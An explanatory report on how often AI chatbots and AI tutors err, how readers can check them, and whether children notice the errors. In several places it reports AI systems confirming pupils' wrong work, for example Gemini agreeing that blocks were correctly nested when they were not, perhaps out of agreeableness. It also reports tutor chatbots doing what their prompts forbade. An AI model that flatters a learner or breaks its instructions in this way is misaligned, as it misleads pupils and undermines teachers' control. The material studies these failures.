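Search helped three of the models but not Claude, which used it most, possibly because Claude searched on many prompts it could already answer well. The judge is also fairly imprecise. Its scores came within one point of people's scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

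An answer written after a search still contains material from the model's memory. In the same study, at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the model had retrieved, and these claims were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's replies, their average accuracy score was 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that the attached citation supported.

### Whether the linked page supports the sentence

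To check a sentence with a link beside it, the reader has to open the page and find the claim there, because links appear beside both correct and incorrect sentences. Often the page doesn't contain the claim.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) give the details behind the one-in-nine figure that NPR reported. They collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026, split them into claims and compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, although according to its cited source the spacecraft would only loop around it. About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

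The true rate is probably somewhat lower. The team did not read cited pages on social media or video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would be about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the software read them.

Cited pages seem to support answers to long health questions much less often. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, give or take about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

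Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of claims about health, but they checked only 74 health overviews, all for searches that were popular at the time. They also counted a claim as supported if any page the overview cited supported it. Agnoli's questions averaged 44 words, and support was lower for the more complex ones. The two teams also used different software to judge support. Given these differences, the gap between 95% and 57% doesn't show that Google's summaries got worse over the summer.

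A missing source doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria, and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. The model may have written the answer mostly from memory and found links for it afterwards, though the study can't confirm this. Still, for 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews made such a claim.

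In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews became more accurate between October and February, but their links fully supported a smaller share of the correct answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. In February, about half of all answers were correct but lacked full support, so a reader who accepted only fully supported answers would have rejected them.

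The longer reports that chatbots write using search have the same weakness. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models and found that deeper searching made citations less factually accurate, while more superficial measures of their quality stayed about the same.

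### Opening the page and reading across sites

Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center findings that people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues describe a field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. Some of those people will have had no reason to click, so these figures measure lost opportunities to check rather than careless reading.

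Illingworth, the researcher whose paper Claude misdescribed, asks the chatbot for the title, author, year and link behind every number, along with the exact sentence that supports it. A reader can check that sentence quickly by searching the page for it. A chatbot can make up the sentence as well as the source, but then the search finds nothing. The reader should also look at the surrounding sentences, since the chatbot may have presented a correlation as a cause or left out a limitation.

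A page that supports an answer can also be wrong itself. Professional fact-checkers often deal with this by "lateral reading". They quickly leave an unfamiliar page and use new tabs to find out who publishes the site and what others report about the claim. This can reveal problems with a clinic's polished site that a close reading of its text would miss.

Agreement among the other sites is weak evidence unless they are independent. Ten pages that copied a date from the same press release will all repeat any mistake in it, so they are weaker evidence than two that used different records. The propaganda networks described earlier rely on this kind of repetition. Tracing each page's information back to its source helps show whether the sites are independent.

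### Asking again

Repeating a question can expose a guess. If a model has no good information about someone's birthday, it may give a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's. Researchers measure this variation with "semantic entropy", a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.
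2. Group the answers that mean the same. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which belong together.
3. Calculate −Σ p × log p, where *p* is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers.

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. If the model gives one answer eight times and another twice, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms). If it gives five different dates twice each, the entropy is 1.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

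Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero, as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked each question 15 extra times and called an error stable if every answer meant the same. Across four open models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 for stable errors, which is close to chance (0.5) or worse. It can be worse than chance because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than stable errors.

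Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If the leading chatbots follow the same pattern, asking again will catch a shrinking share of their remaining mistakes. But the models in the study are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters.

Other work suggests that repeating a question is a limited check on its own. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. *BEACON* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.595 on a newer test, while its own method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reached 0.825.

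Few users will ask a question 15 times, but asking it twice more can expose some errors. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time, there is a 9% chance that both extra tries repeat it, compared with 90% if it gives that answer 95% of the time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under any phrasing, so changing the wording may also help.

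When a question has only one right answer, two different replies prove that at least one is wrong. Two identical replies prove much less.

### Asking a second model

Checking a chatbot's answers against a second model helps less the more often the two make the same mistakes, even if different companies trained them. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a second model answers the same questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer in 6 of those 10 cases, comparing the answers can reveal only the other 4 errors.

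| | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 81 | 9 |
| 10 wrong answers | 6 | 4 |

The two models agree on 87 answers, 6 of which are wrong. Accepting only the answers they agree on reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.9%, but someone has to settle the 13 disagreements. If the second model had repeated only one of the ten mistakes, the rate would have fallen to 1.2% (1 in 82).

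These numbers are assumptions, but models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, so switching to another company's model helps only slightly.

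*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer often lost the vote. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models chose the same wrong answer to one question with ten options, which might also mean that the answer key was wrong.

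Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because they offer only a few wrong answers and often include a tempting one. Tan and colleagues used questions without options and found much less overlap. Only 9.6% of Qwen 2.5 14B's stable errors were also stable errors for Llama 3.1 70B. The overlap on a single try would be higher, because this figure counts only cases where Llama repeated the same mistake every time.

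Checking an answer against a second model is likely to work best on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because two models that don't know the date will rarely guess the same one. It should work worst on popular misconceptions and on facts easily confused with a better-known one, because both models have learned the same wrong association from similar text.

The second model should get the original question without the first model's answer, which would sway it as a user's guess would. A model that grades answers against its own knowledge will still approve any mistake it shares. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

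### What a check costs

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. People tell him that this cancels out the time the chatbot saved.

They may well be right about routine checking. Suppose a chatbot saves five minutes on each of 20 answers, or 100 minutes in total. Checking a figure in every answer would take 40 minutes, so the chatbot would still save 60. Reading around every answer would take 200 minutes, which is 100 more than the chatbot saved. Reading around only the two most important answers would take 20 minutes and still save 80. Illingworth's own rule is also selective, since he asks for the source of numbers and of statements that he intends to repeat.

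A check pays for itself when

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × harm of an error > cost of the check

The harm and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as minutes. For a two-minute check that catches 80% of errors, the break-even points are:

| Chance that the answer is wrong | The check pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 hours |
| 10% | 25 minutes |
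| 30% | about 8 minutes |

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. A wrong cooking time for pasta wastes a few minutes, so an answer that is 99% reliable isn't worth checking. Chatbots working from memory often invent references, and an invented reference in a court filing can cost thousands of dollars, so every reference in a filing is worth checking. A drug dose needs a check even when an error is very unlikely, because the harm could be permanent.

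The type of question also determines which check to use.

| Question | Check that a wrong answer would probably fail | Check that a wrong answer could easily pass |
|---|---|---|
| Date or name for an obscure subject | Finding it on two sites that used different records | Asking "Are you sure?" |
| Reference | Looking up the title or DOI in a database | Seeing whether the format looks right |
| What a source says | Finding the passage in the source | Confirming that the source exists |
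| Current rule or rate | Reading the official page and its date | Asking a second chatbot without web search |
| Something in a picture | Looking or counting again | Asking the same chatbot again |
| Popular belief | Reading a specialist source on the subject | Asking a second model |
| Health advice | Asking a pharmacist or doctor who knows the person's medicines and conditions | Seeing that the answer has links |

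People can recognise most of these question types without knowing the answer, because they know when they are asking for a reference, a tax rate or a dose. A false premise is harder to spot, because someone who knew that a scene wasn't in a film wouldn't have asked about it. Checking an answer about a particular scene, study or product feature therefore starts with looking up whether it exists.

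## Errors made by AI tutors

A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer must be −3 because the numbers are negative. That answer is correct, but the same reasoning would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. An AI tutor (a chatbot set up for teaching by its maker, a school or a prompt) could solve both problems correctly and still fail this pupil by replying "Well done" without correcting the reasoning.

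Besides knowing the subject, a tutor has to judge whether the pupil's answer is correct, find where the reasoning failed, and choose what to say next. That choice depends on the pupil as well as the mistake. A full solution leaves the pupil nothing to work out, while repeated hints can frustrate someone who is stuck.

### Missed errors and false errors

*EduWild*, a study of chatbots that teachers set up (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), names the two ways a tutor can misjudge a pupil's work. A "missed error" occurs when the tutor overlooks a mistake or confirms a wrong answer, for example by praising a pupil who writes 7 × 8 = 54. A "false error" occurs when the tutor marks correct work as wrong, perhaps because a valid proof differs from the reference answer.

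As with questions that assume something false, a test has to measure both kinds of error.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested whether models notice flawed reasoning behind a right answer. The test used 20,964 pupil responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each response included an explanation that experts had labelled as sound or flawed. In 343 responses (1.6%), the pupil had reached the right answer through a misconception.

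| Model | Flawed reasoning detected behind right answers | Sound reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 55% |
| T5-small, trained for this task | 57% | 95% |

The first column is based on only 61 test cases, so each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points, but the gap between Gemini and T5 is statistically significant. T5 could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly but had difficulty judging the reasoning. It seems to have learned that a right answer means right reasoning. Llama detected as many flawed explanations as Gemini, but it also rejected nearly half of the sound ones.

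Even Gemini would raise more false alarms than correct ones, because flawed reasoning behind a right answer is rare. About 16 in 1,000 responses would have this problem, and Gemini would detect about 14 of them. Imran and Bulathwela estimate 4.3 false alarms per true detection, but that estimate seems to apply Gemini's 6% false-alarm rate to all the other responses, including those with wrong answers. Applying the rate only to the roughly 600 right answers with sound reasoning gives 36 false alarms, or about 2.6 per true detection.

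A tutor that acted on every flagged answer would therefore challenge many pupils who had reasoned correctly. The flags could still help a teacher, who could find 14 of the 16 misconceptions by reading about 50 flagged answers instead of all 616 or so correct ones.

Two questions, (−8) − (−5) and solving A/10 = 9/15 for A, accounted for 71% of the cases. In both, a common faulty method gives the right answer for those numbers. Question writers can check for such coincidences and choose different numbers.

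### Putting the solution in the prompt

An AI tutor is less likely to give wrong feedback if its prompt contains the solution. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tried this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey, and reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (published in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). Some classes practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, GPT Base, others with GPT Tutor, whose prompt included the solutions, and a control group with only textbooks and notes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which is now very old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

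GPT Base's prompt contained the problem but not the solution. To measure the chatbot's accuracy, the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It used faulty logic in 42% of its answers and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

GPT Tutor's prompt added the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes with advice on responding to them, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the full solution. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For this problem, the prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it, and a mistake pupils might make, which was taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. Bastani and colleagues say that GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes, but they did not measure its error rate.

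After practising, the pupils took an exam without help. Each chatbot row below shows the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | ≈42.1% | ≈26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | ≈64.5% | ≈31.7% |

GPT Base's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for its pupils' lower exam scores. On problems where it often used faulty logic, pupils did worse in practice but not significantly worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues think many pupils just copied its answers. A tutor that was always right could still harm learning if it gave answers away. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than the control group.

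### LearnLM under supervision

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google adapted for teaching. When a pupil answered a question wrongly, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat, depending on the pupil's group. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

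Eedi's software gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it, so LearnLM's main task was to work out a reply.

Human tutors changed 25.6% of the AI tutor's 3,617 drafts. About 44% of their changes adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was tired of questions, and about 20% adjusted the tone. The tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, equal to 0.1% of all drafts. This rate is a minimum, because the count excludes any errors in drafts the tutors had approved.

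| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at correcting the original mistake. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next topic is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4.

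These results are for LearnLM and a qualified teacher working together. If tutors had a 25.6% chance of changing each draft, independently of the others, pupils would see every draft exactly as LearnLM wrote it in only about 5% of conversations with ten drafts.

The number of errors in the drafts doesn't show how LearnLM would perform unsupervised either, because it wrote each draft in a conversation that a tutor had already corrected. Without the tutor, a confusing message would have stayed in the conversation and affected the pupil's reply, and then LearnLM's next message. Measuring how often this happens would require a group of pupils using LearnLM without supervision, which the trial didn't have.

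### Chatbots that teachers set up

Liu and colleagues studied chatbots in ordinary use, with no tutor approving the messages. They collected 900 conversations, held between February 2025 and July 2026, with 35 chatbots that educators had set up and shared with their intended users. All the users were adults, so the results are only indirect evidence about children. An AI judge labelled most of the conversations, after agreeing closely with human raters on a sample of 45.

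| Problem | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Skipped a step that the teacher's prompt required | 53.8% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% |
| Did something the prompt forbade | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content, including wrong marking | 10.1% |

The chatbots missed student errors in no more than 10% of conversations and marked correct work as wrong in no more than 10%. These rates may understate how often chatbots misjudge student work, because many of them answered questions about a course or helped with tasks and had little student work to judge.

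The 10.1% figure is the share of conversations with at least one error, so it is not comparable with LearnLM's 0.1% of messages. If a conversation has three or four chatbot replies, an error rate of about 3% per reply would produce the 10.1% figure.

### Gemini watching a child's screen

Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, tested a tutor that had to judge children's work without a reference solution. Twenty-three children aged 9 to 13 took part at a German school in December 2025. They worked on exercises in Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks, and talked to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could see their screens. Its prompt described the exercise and told it not to reveal the solution.

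Before the lessons, one of the researchers had tried the tutor in a quiet room, describing one planted mistake at a time.

| | Researcher's test | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an existing mistake, as a share of replies where there was one to address | 15.7% | 61.5% |
| Reported a mistake that didn't exist | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Gave a factually wrong instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Made a central factual error | 15.3% | 17.0% |

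(The last three rows are shares of all replies about the exercises.)

Central factual errors were about as common in both settings, so they can't explain why Gemini missed so many more mistakes in the classroom. In one exchange, Gemini asked where some blocks were, the child said "yes", and Gemini confirmed that the blocks were correctly nested, although the screen showed that they weren't. Another child told someone in the room that Gemini had said "great" when told that the program didn't run properly.

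The children often interrupted, and their messages were typically about six words long. Jacobs and colleagues could not determine whether Gemini had misread the screens, misheard the children or just agreed with them, as chatbots often do with adults.

The 61.5% is a share of replies, so a single mistake that Gemini overlooked five times is counted five times. Google had also updated the model between the two tests, and the model is no longer current. But the gap is large enough to show that a careful adult's test can greatly underestimate how often a tutor will fail with children.

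### What a reliable tutor needs

Supplying solutions works best for subjects with exact answers and for questions prepared in advance. The LearnLM team cautions that its trial provides limited evidence about more interpretive subjects, such as history and literature. A tutor given a model answer can also wrongly reject other valid answers. To prevent this, GPT Tutor's prompt included instructions to accept equivalent answers. It also included instructions to ask for an explanation when a pupil gave the right answer without help, which could expose a misconception like the one about (−8) − (−5).

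Prompts need testing because they can contain mistakes or have side effects. Bastani and colleagues print an example prompt for GPT-4 that gives the pupil's topic as conditional propositions, although the problem is about parallel lines. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten chatbots, including one to check reasoning and calculations, and tested them with 200 college students who role-played the intended users. The share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%, but the share in which the chatbot gave away a solution too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

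Human review catches some of the remaining errors, but having a teacher approve every message is expensive. The cost per pupil may be lower than for ordinary tutoring, since 14 of the 17 tutors in the LearnLM trial said the most useful feature was being able to support several pupils at once. A school that can't afford this could have teachers review only the responses that software flags, though they would miss any errors the software misses.

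The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. Under the current version, which the department updated on 19 January 2026, suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users, test each new model before release and support their claims with evidence. Products for learners should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt.

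The standards on design and testing don't set a maximum error rate or mention missed and false errors, so a school that wants those figures has to ask the supplier. In November 2026 the government made further proposals that cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

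## Whether children notice a tutor's errors, and what helps them

Suppose an AI tutor teaches a pupil to add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Anyone who can add fractions will reject this, but the pupil hasn't learned how yet. The next exercises build on the false rule, and the pupil becomes more sure of it each time they apply it and the tutor agrees. The pupil may use the rule for weeks, whereas an adult who asks a chatbot for a single fact may be misled only once.

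A pupil whose tutor adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators could still catch the mistake by knowing that two halves make a whole. The tutor's rule gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/4, which is only 1/2. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, describe earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's mistakes about them. On unfamiliar subjects, children tended to trust it too much. Some believed a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked tidy and logical.

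Only a few studies have tested whether children notice a tutor's errors. The best evidence on what happens when learners miss them comes from college students and adults.

### Primary pupils and a robot's mathematics

In 2023 a humanoid robot called Pepper read out ChatGPT's answers to maths questions at a primary school in Hatfield, England. *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, by Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, reports how 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 responded. The model, GPT-3.5, had given faulty answers or explanations for 13 of 29 questions from the Year 3 curriculum (ages 7 to 8).

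Each group of pupils got 20 of the questions, and the robot gave faulty replies to half of them. For each question, the pupils wrote down their own answer, heard the robot's and rated whether the robot's answer was correct. After a faulty reply, the robot apologised and gave the right answer.

The pupils recognised 72% of the wrong answers and 76.5% of the right ones. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether they had solved the problem themselves. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the study's charts.

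| Pupils who said the robot was wrong | Own answer right | Own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot was wrong | 81% (176 of 217) | 64% (156 of 243) |
| When the robot was right | 4% (22 of 533) | 44% (108 of 248) |

Pupils who had the right answer were very good at telling the robot's correct answers from its wrong ones. Pupils who had a wrong answer rejected many of the robot's answers, both correct and wrong, probably because they noticed that its answers differed from theirs. If the right answer is 14, a pupil who wrote 12 and rejected the robot's 15 counts as having spotted the error. The 72% therefore overstates how many pupils knew what was wrong.

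Pupils were much worse at noticing errors when a reply was only partly wrong, which usually meant a right answer with a faulty explanation. They called 35% of these replies wrong and 44% correct. Such errors matter a lot in a tutor, because the explanation is what the pupil is supposed to learn.

The conditions also made errors easier to notice than they would be at home. The researchers asked about every answer, and the pupils soon learned that the robot was often wrong. Many pupils were older than the questions were meant for, although the higher year groups did no better.

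### Trust after a visible mistake

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested what children do once they know a machine has been wrong. In an online game, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults chose the name of an unfamiliar object from three made-up words. Before each choice, a partner on video, either a robot or a woman, suggested a word. The partner was right about the first four objects and wrong about the last four, and players learned the correct word after each choice.

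| Followed the partner's suggestion | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| On the first object | about 61% | about 81% |
| After one mistake | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| After two mistakes | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| After three mistakes | 11–25% | 32–46% |

(The ranges cover six versions of the game, which differed in the partner and in how it reacted to its mistakes. Guessing at random would match the suggestion a third of the time.)

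The share of suggestions that players followed fell from the accurate part of the game to the inaccurate part, by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ significantly from the drop in either of the other groups.

These results are evidence against the idea that children simply trust machines. The children initially trusted the robot about as much as the woman, and the older ones gave up on an unreliable partner faster than adults did. But the experiment doesn't show that children can detect errors, because the words were made up and players discovered the mistakes only because the game revealed them. Usually nobody points out an AI tutor's mistakes, and even the adults in the experiments by Jones and colleagues adjusted their trust only when they learned the correct answers.

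The older children were also more willing to keep following a robot that apologised than a woman who gave the same apology. Chatbots apologise readily when a user corrects them, which may preserve a child's trust without making the next answer more accurate.

Other research is less reassuring. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, cite findings that children aged 6 to 11 overestimate the intelligence of voice assistants. They also cite evidence that older children are less likely to treat a machine as a person but more likely to believe what it tells them.

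### Chatbots that pupils built

In a study published in September 2026, Ozturk and colleagues had 115 pupils aged about 7 to 18 build chatbots. Another model graded each chatbot's instructions for clarity, precision and consistency. When pupils tested a chatbot with any low grade, the software secretly rewrote its reply to be fluent but wrong. The errors stopped once the instructions had improved enough.

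The researchers don't report how often pupils noticed these errors. Pupils may also have learned a misleading lesson from the study's design. One pupil aged 10 to 13 responded to a run of false answers by adding a rule to "always double-check information", and found that it helped a lot. The rule may have helped only because clearer instructions turned off the planted errors. Real chatbots can keep inventing things when told not to, as Seifi and Seyfi found with references.

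The study is more informative about what pupils think a trustworthy chatbot is. They set its confidence from 1 to 3, where 3 made it state answers without hedging. The average was 2.68 in the youngest group, 2.62 among 10- to 13-year-olds and 2.29 among 14- to 18-year-olds. The oldest group also made its chatbots more open about their limits. Age may not explain these differences, since the three groups attended different courses.

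The 10- to 13-year-olds deliberately made 10 of their 34 hobby chatbots give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil called both a false chatbot and a serious one "pretty trustworthy" because each did its job, so when a child calls a tutor trustworthy, it is worth asking what they mean. The pupils had just had lessons on AI errors and said they understood such errors better, but many still made their chatbots sound as certain as possible.

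### Older learners with a textbook at hand

There is some evidence of harm to teenagers, but no good estimate of how many errors they miss. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) describes a study of 153 high school students in Taiwan who were learning to program. Those who used ChatGPT for three weeks ended with lower scores and less confidence in their ability than those who didn't. The researchers blamed unclear explanations, errors and over-reliance, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

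In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people noticed a chatbot's errors, though only among college students and adult learners. The 177 participants studied introductory statistics online with a chatbot, and the researchers planted specific factual errors in its replies. Participants could consult a textbook and search the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and correct reports earned a small bonus.

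Participants whose chatbot made errors had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They answered 25% to 30% of the related practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made no errors.

Accuracy fell most among women and among people who started out knowing less about statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This strategy fails for beginners, who may have false beliefs about the topic or none at all.

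The adults' 15% and the Hatfield pupils' 72% don't show that children are better than adults at noticing errors. The pupils had to judge every answer, on mathematics that most of them had probably been taught, whereas the adults were learning something new and had to decide for themselves when to be suspicious. A child learning a new topic from an AI tutor is closer to the adults' situation, but nobody has run Li's experiment with children.

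As models improve, they make fewer errors, but learners may find the remaining ones harder to spot. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, gave engineering students faulty ChatGPT solutions in exams and asked them to find the errors. In 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of the many errors in a solution by GPT-4. In 2025, only 11 of 30 found all three errors in a solution by the newer o1, and seven found none. The problems were different, but o1's main error was also subtler, because it chose a plausible strategy that didn't give the best result. A newer model, o3, got essentially the right answer.

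### Shorter answers and stated doubt

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then tested two changes to the chatbot, again for a statistics or similar technical subject rather than children's lessons. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, they report that shorter replies helped learners detect errors of logic, perhaps because there was less text to follow. But shorter replies did not make learners consult other sources more often, which they would need to do to catch a false fact.

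In the other version, the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Expressing doubt in every answer doesn't help learners tell which ones to check, and some may use the chatbot less without studying the topic another way.

### What each age group can check

The table gives a reasonable way to apply this evidence. Its age bands roughly match the groups studied, but no study has tested these arrangements as a whole.

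| Age | Suitable use of an AI tutor | What can confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | Games and questions with an adult present | The adult, who should know the answer already |
| 7–11 | Practice on topics the class has covered, with the child answering first | An answer key, with a teacher to settle disagreements |
| 11–15 | The same, plus explanations that the pupil compares with a textbook | The textbook, with a teacher checking a sample |
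| 16 and over | Revision, and new topics alongside a course text | The course text and worked examples |

Answering first gives the child something to compare with the tutor's answer. The Hatfield results suggest this helps a great deal when the child's answer is right and much less when it is wrong. They don't show how much the attempt itself helps, because every pupil made one. An attempt can also falsely reassure the child. One of Talkington and Molzahn's students solved the problem alone, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know how to continue.

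When a child and a tutor disagree, it is therefore best to check an answer key, whichever of them seems more convincing. This also helps keep the child from rejecting correct answers. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students taking a quiz ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in about 4%.

Li suggests keeping chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) supports this indirectly, since undergraduates who knew more about programming seemed better at judging an AI's advice about it. But the pupils who most need an explanation would then have less access to the chatbot. A teacher can give them the first explanation and leave the practice to the chatbot.

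### Teachers' time

Helal and colleagues recommend that teachers verify AI-generated material and not leave learners alone with it, but they didn't measure how long verification takes. That depends mostly on whether the answers exist before the lesson. Someone can check 29 prepared answers once for all pupils, but a live chatbot writes a new reply to each child, so every reply has to be checked separately.

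Teachers could instead check only the answers that pupils question. In Hatfield, pupils objected to 72% of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. If the same rates applied to a tutor that was wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 answers would lead to about 36 justified objections and 158 unjustified ones. A teacher would have to check more than five objections for each error found, and would still miss 14 of the 50 errors.

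The teacher could still use the unjustified objections to find out who had misunderstood the topic, since 108 of the 130 in Hatfield came from pupils whose own answer was wrong.

### Practice at finding errors

Dangol and colleagues built a game that lets children see a chatbot fail. It uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a player works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In two sessions, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles, asked GPT-4o to solve the same ones and then tried to help it with hints.

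At first the children expected the AI to succeed, and one said that "AI kind of knows everything". Even children who couldn't yet read fluently recognised its wrong grids at once, but errors in its written explanations were harder to find. When one explanation contradicted itself about the colour of the corners, one child said it was right before another noticed the problem. Two children pressed the answer button repeatedly, saw the answer change each time and concluded on their own that the AI was guessing.

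The game works because the children can solve the puzzles and see the right answer next to the wrong one. They can't make that comparison when a history lesson includes a false date, and the study didn't test whether they became better at spotting errors elsewhere. Some may have become too distrustful, as one decided that "AI is stupid". The game also needs a model that fails puzzles children find easy, and newer models may solve these. Counting objects in a crowded picture, which was still hard for leading models in late 2026, might be a good replacement.

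For older pupils, lessons can include practice on real answers. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned why language models make mistakes, discussed faulty answers and practised improving prompts. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

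| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
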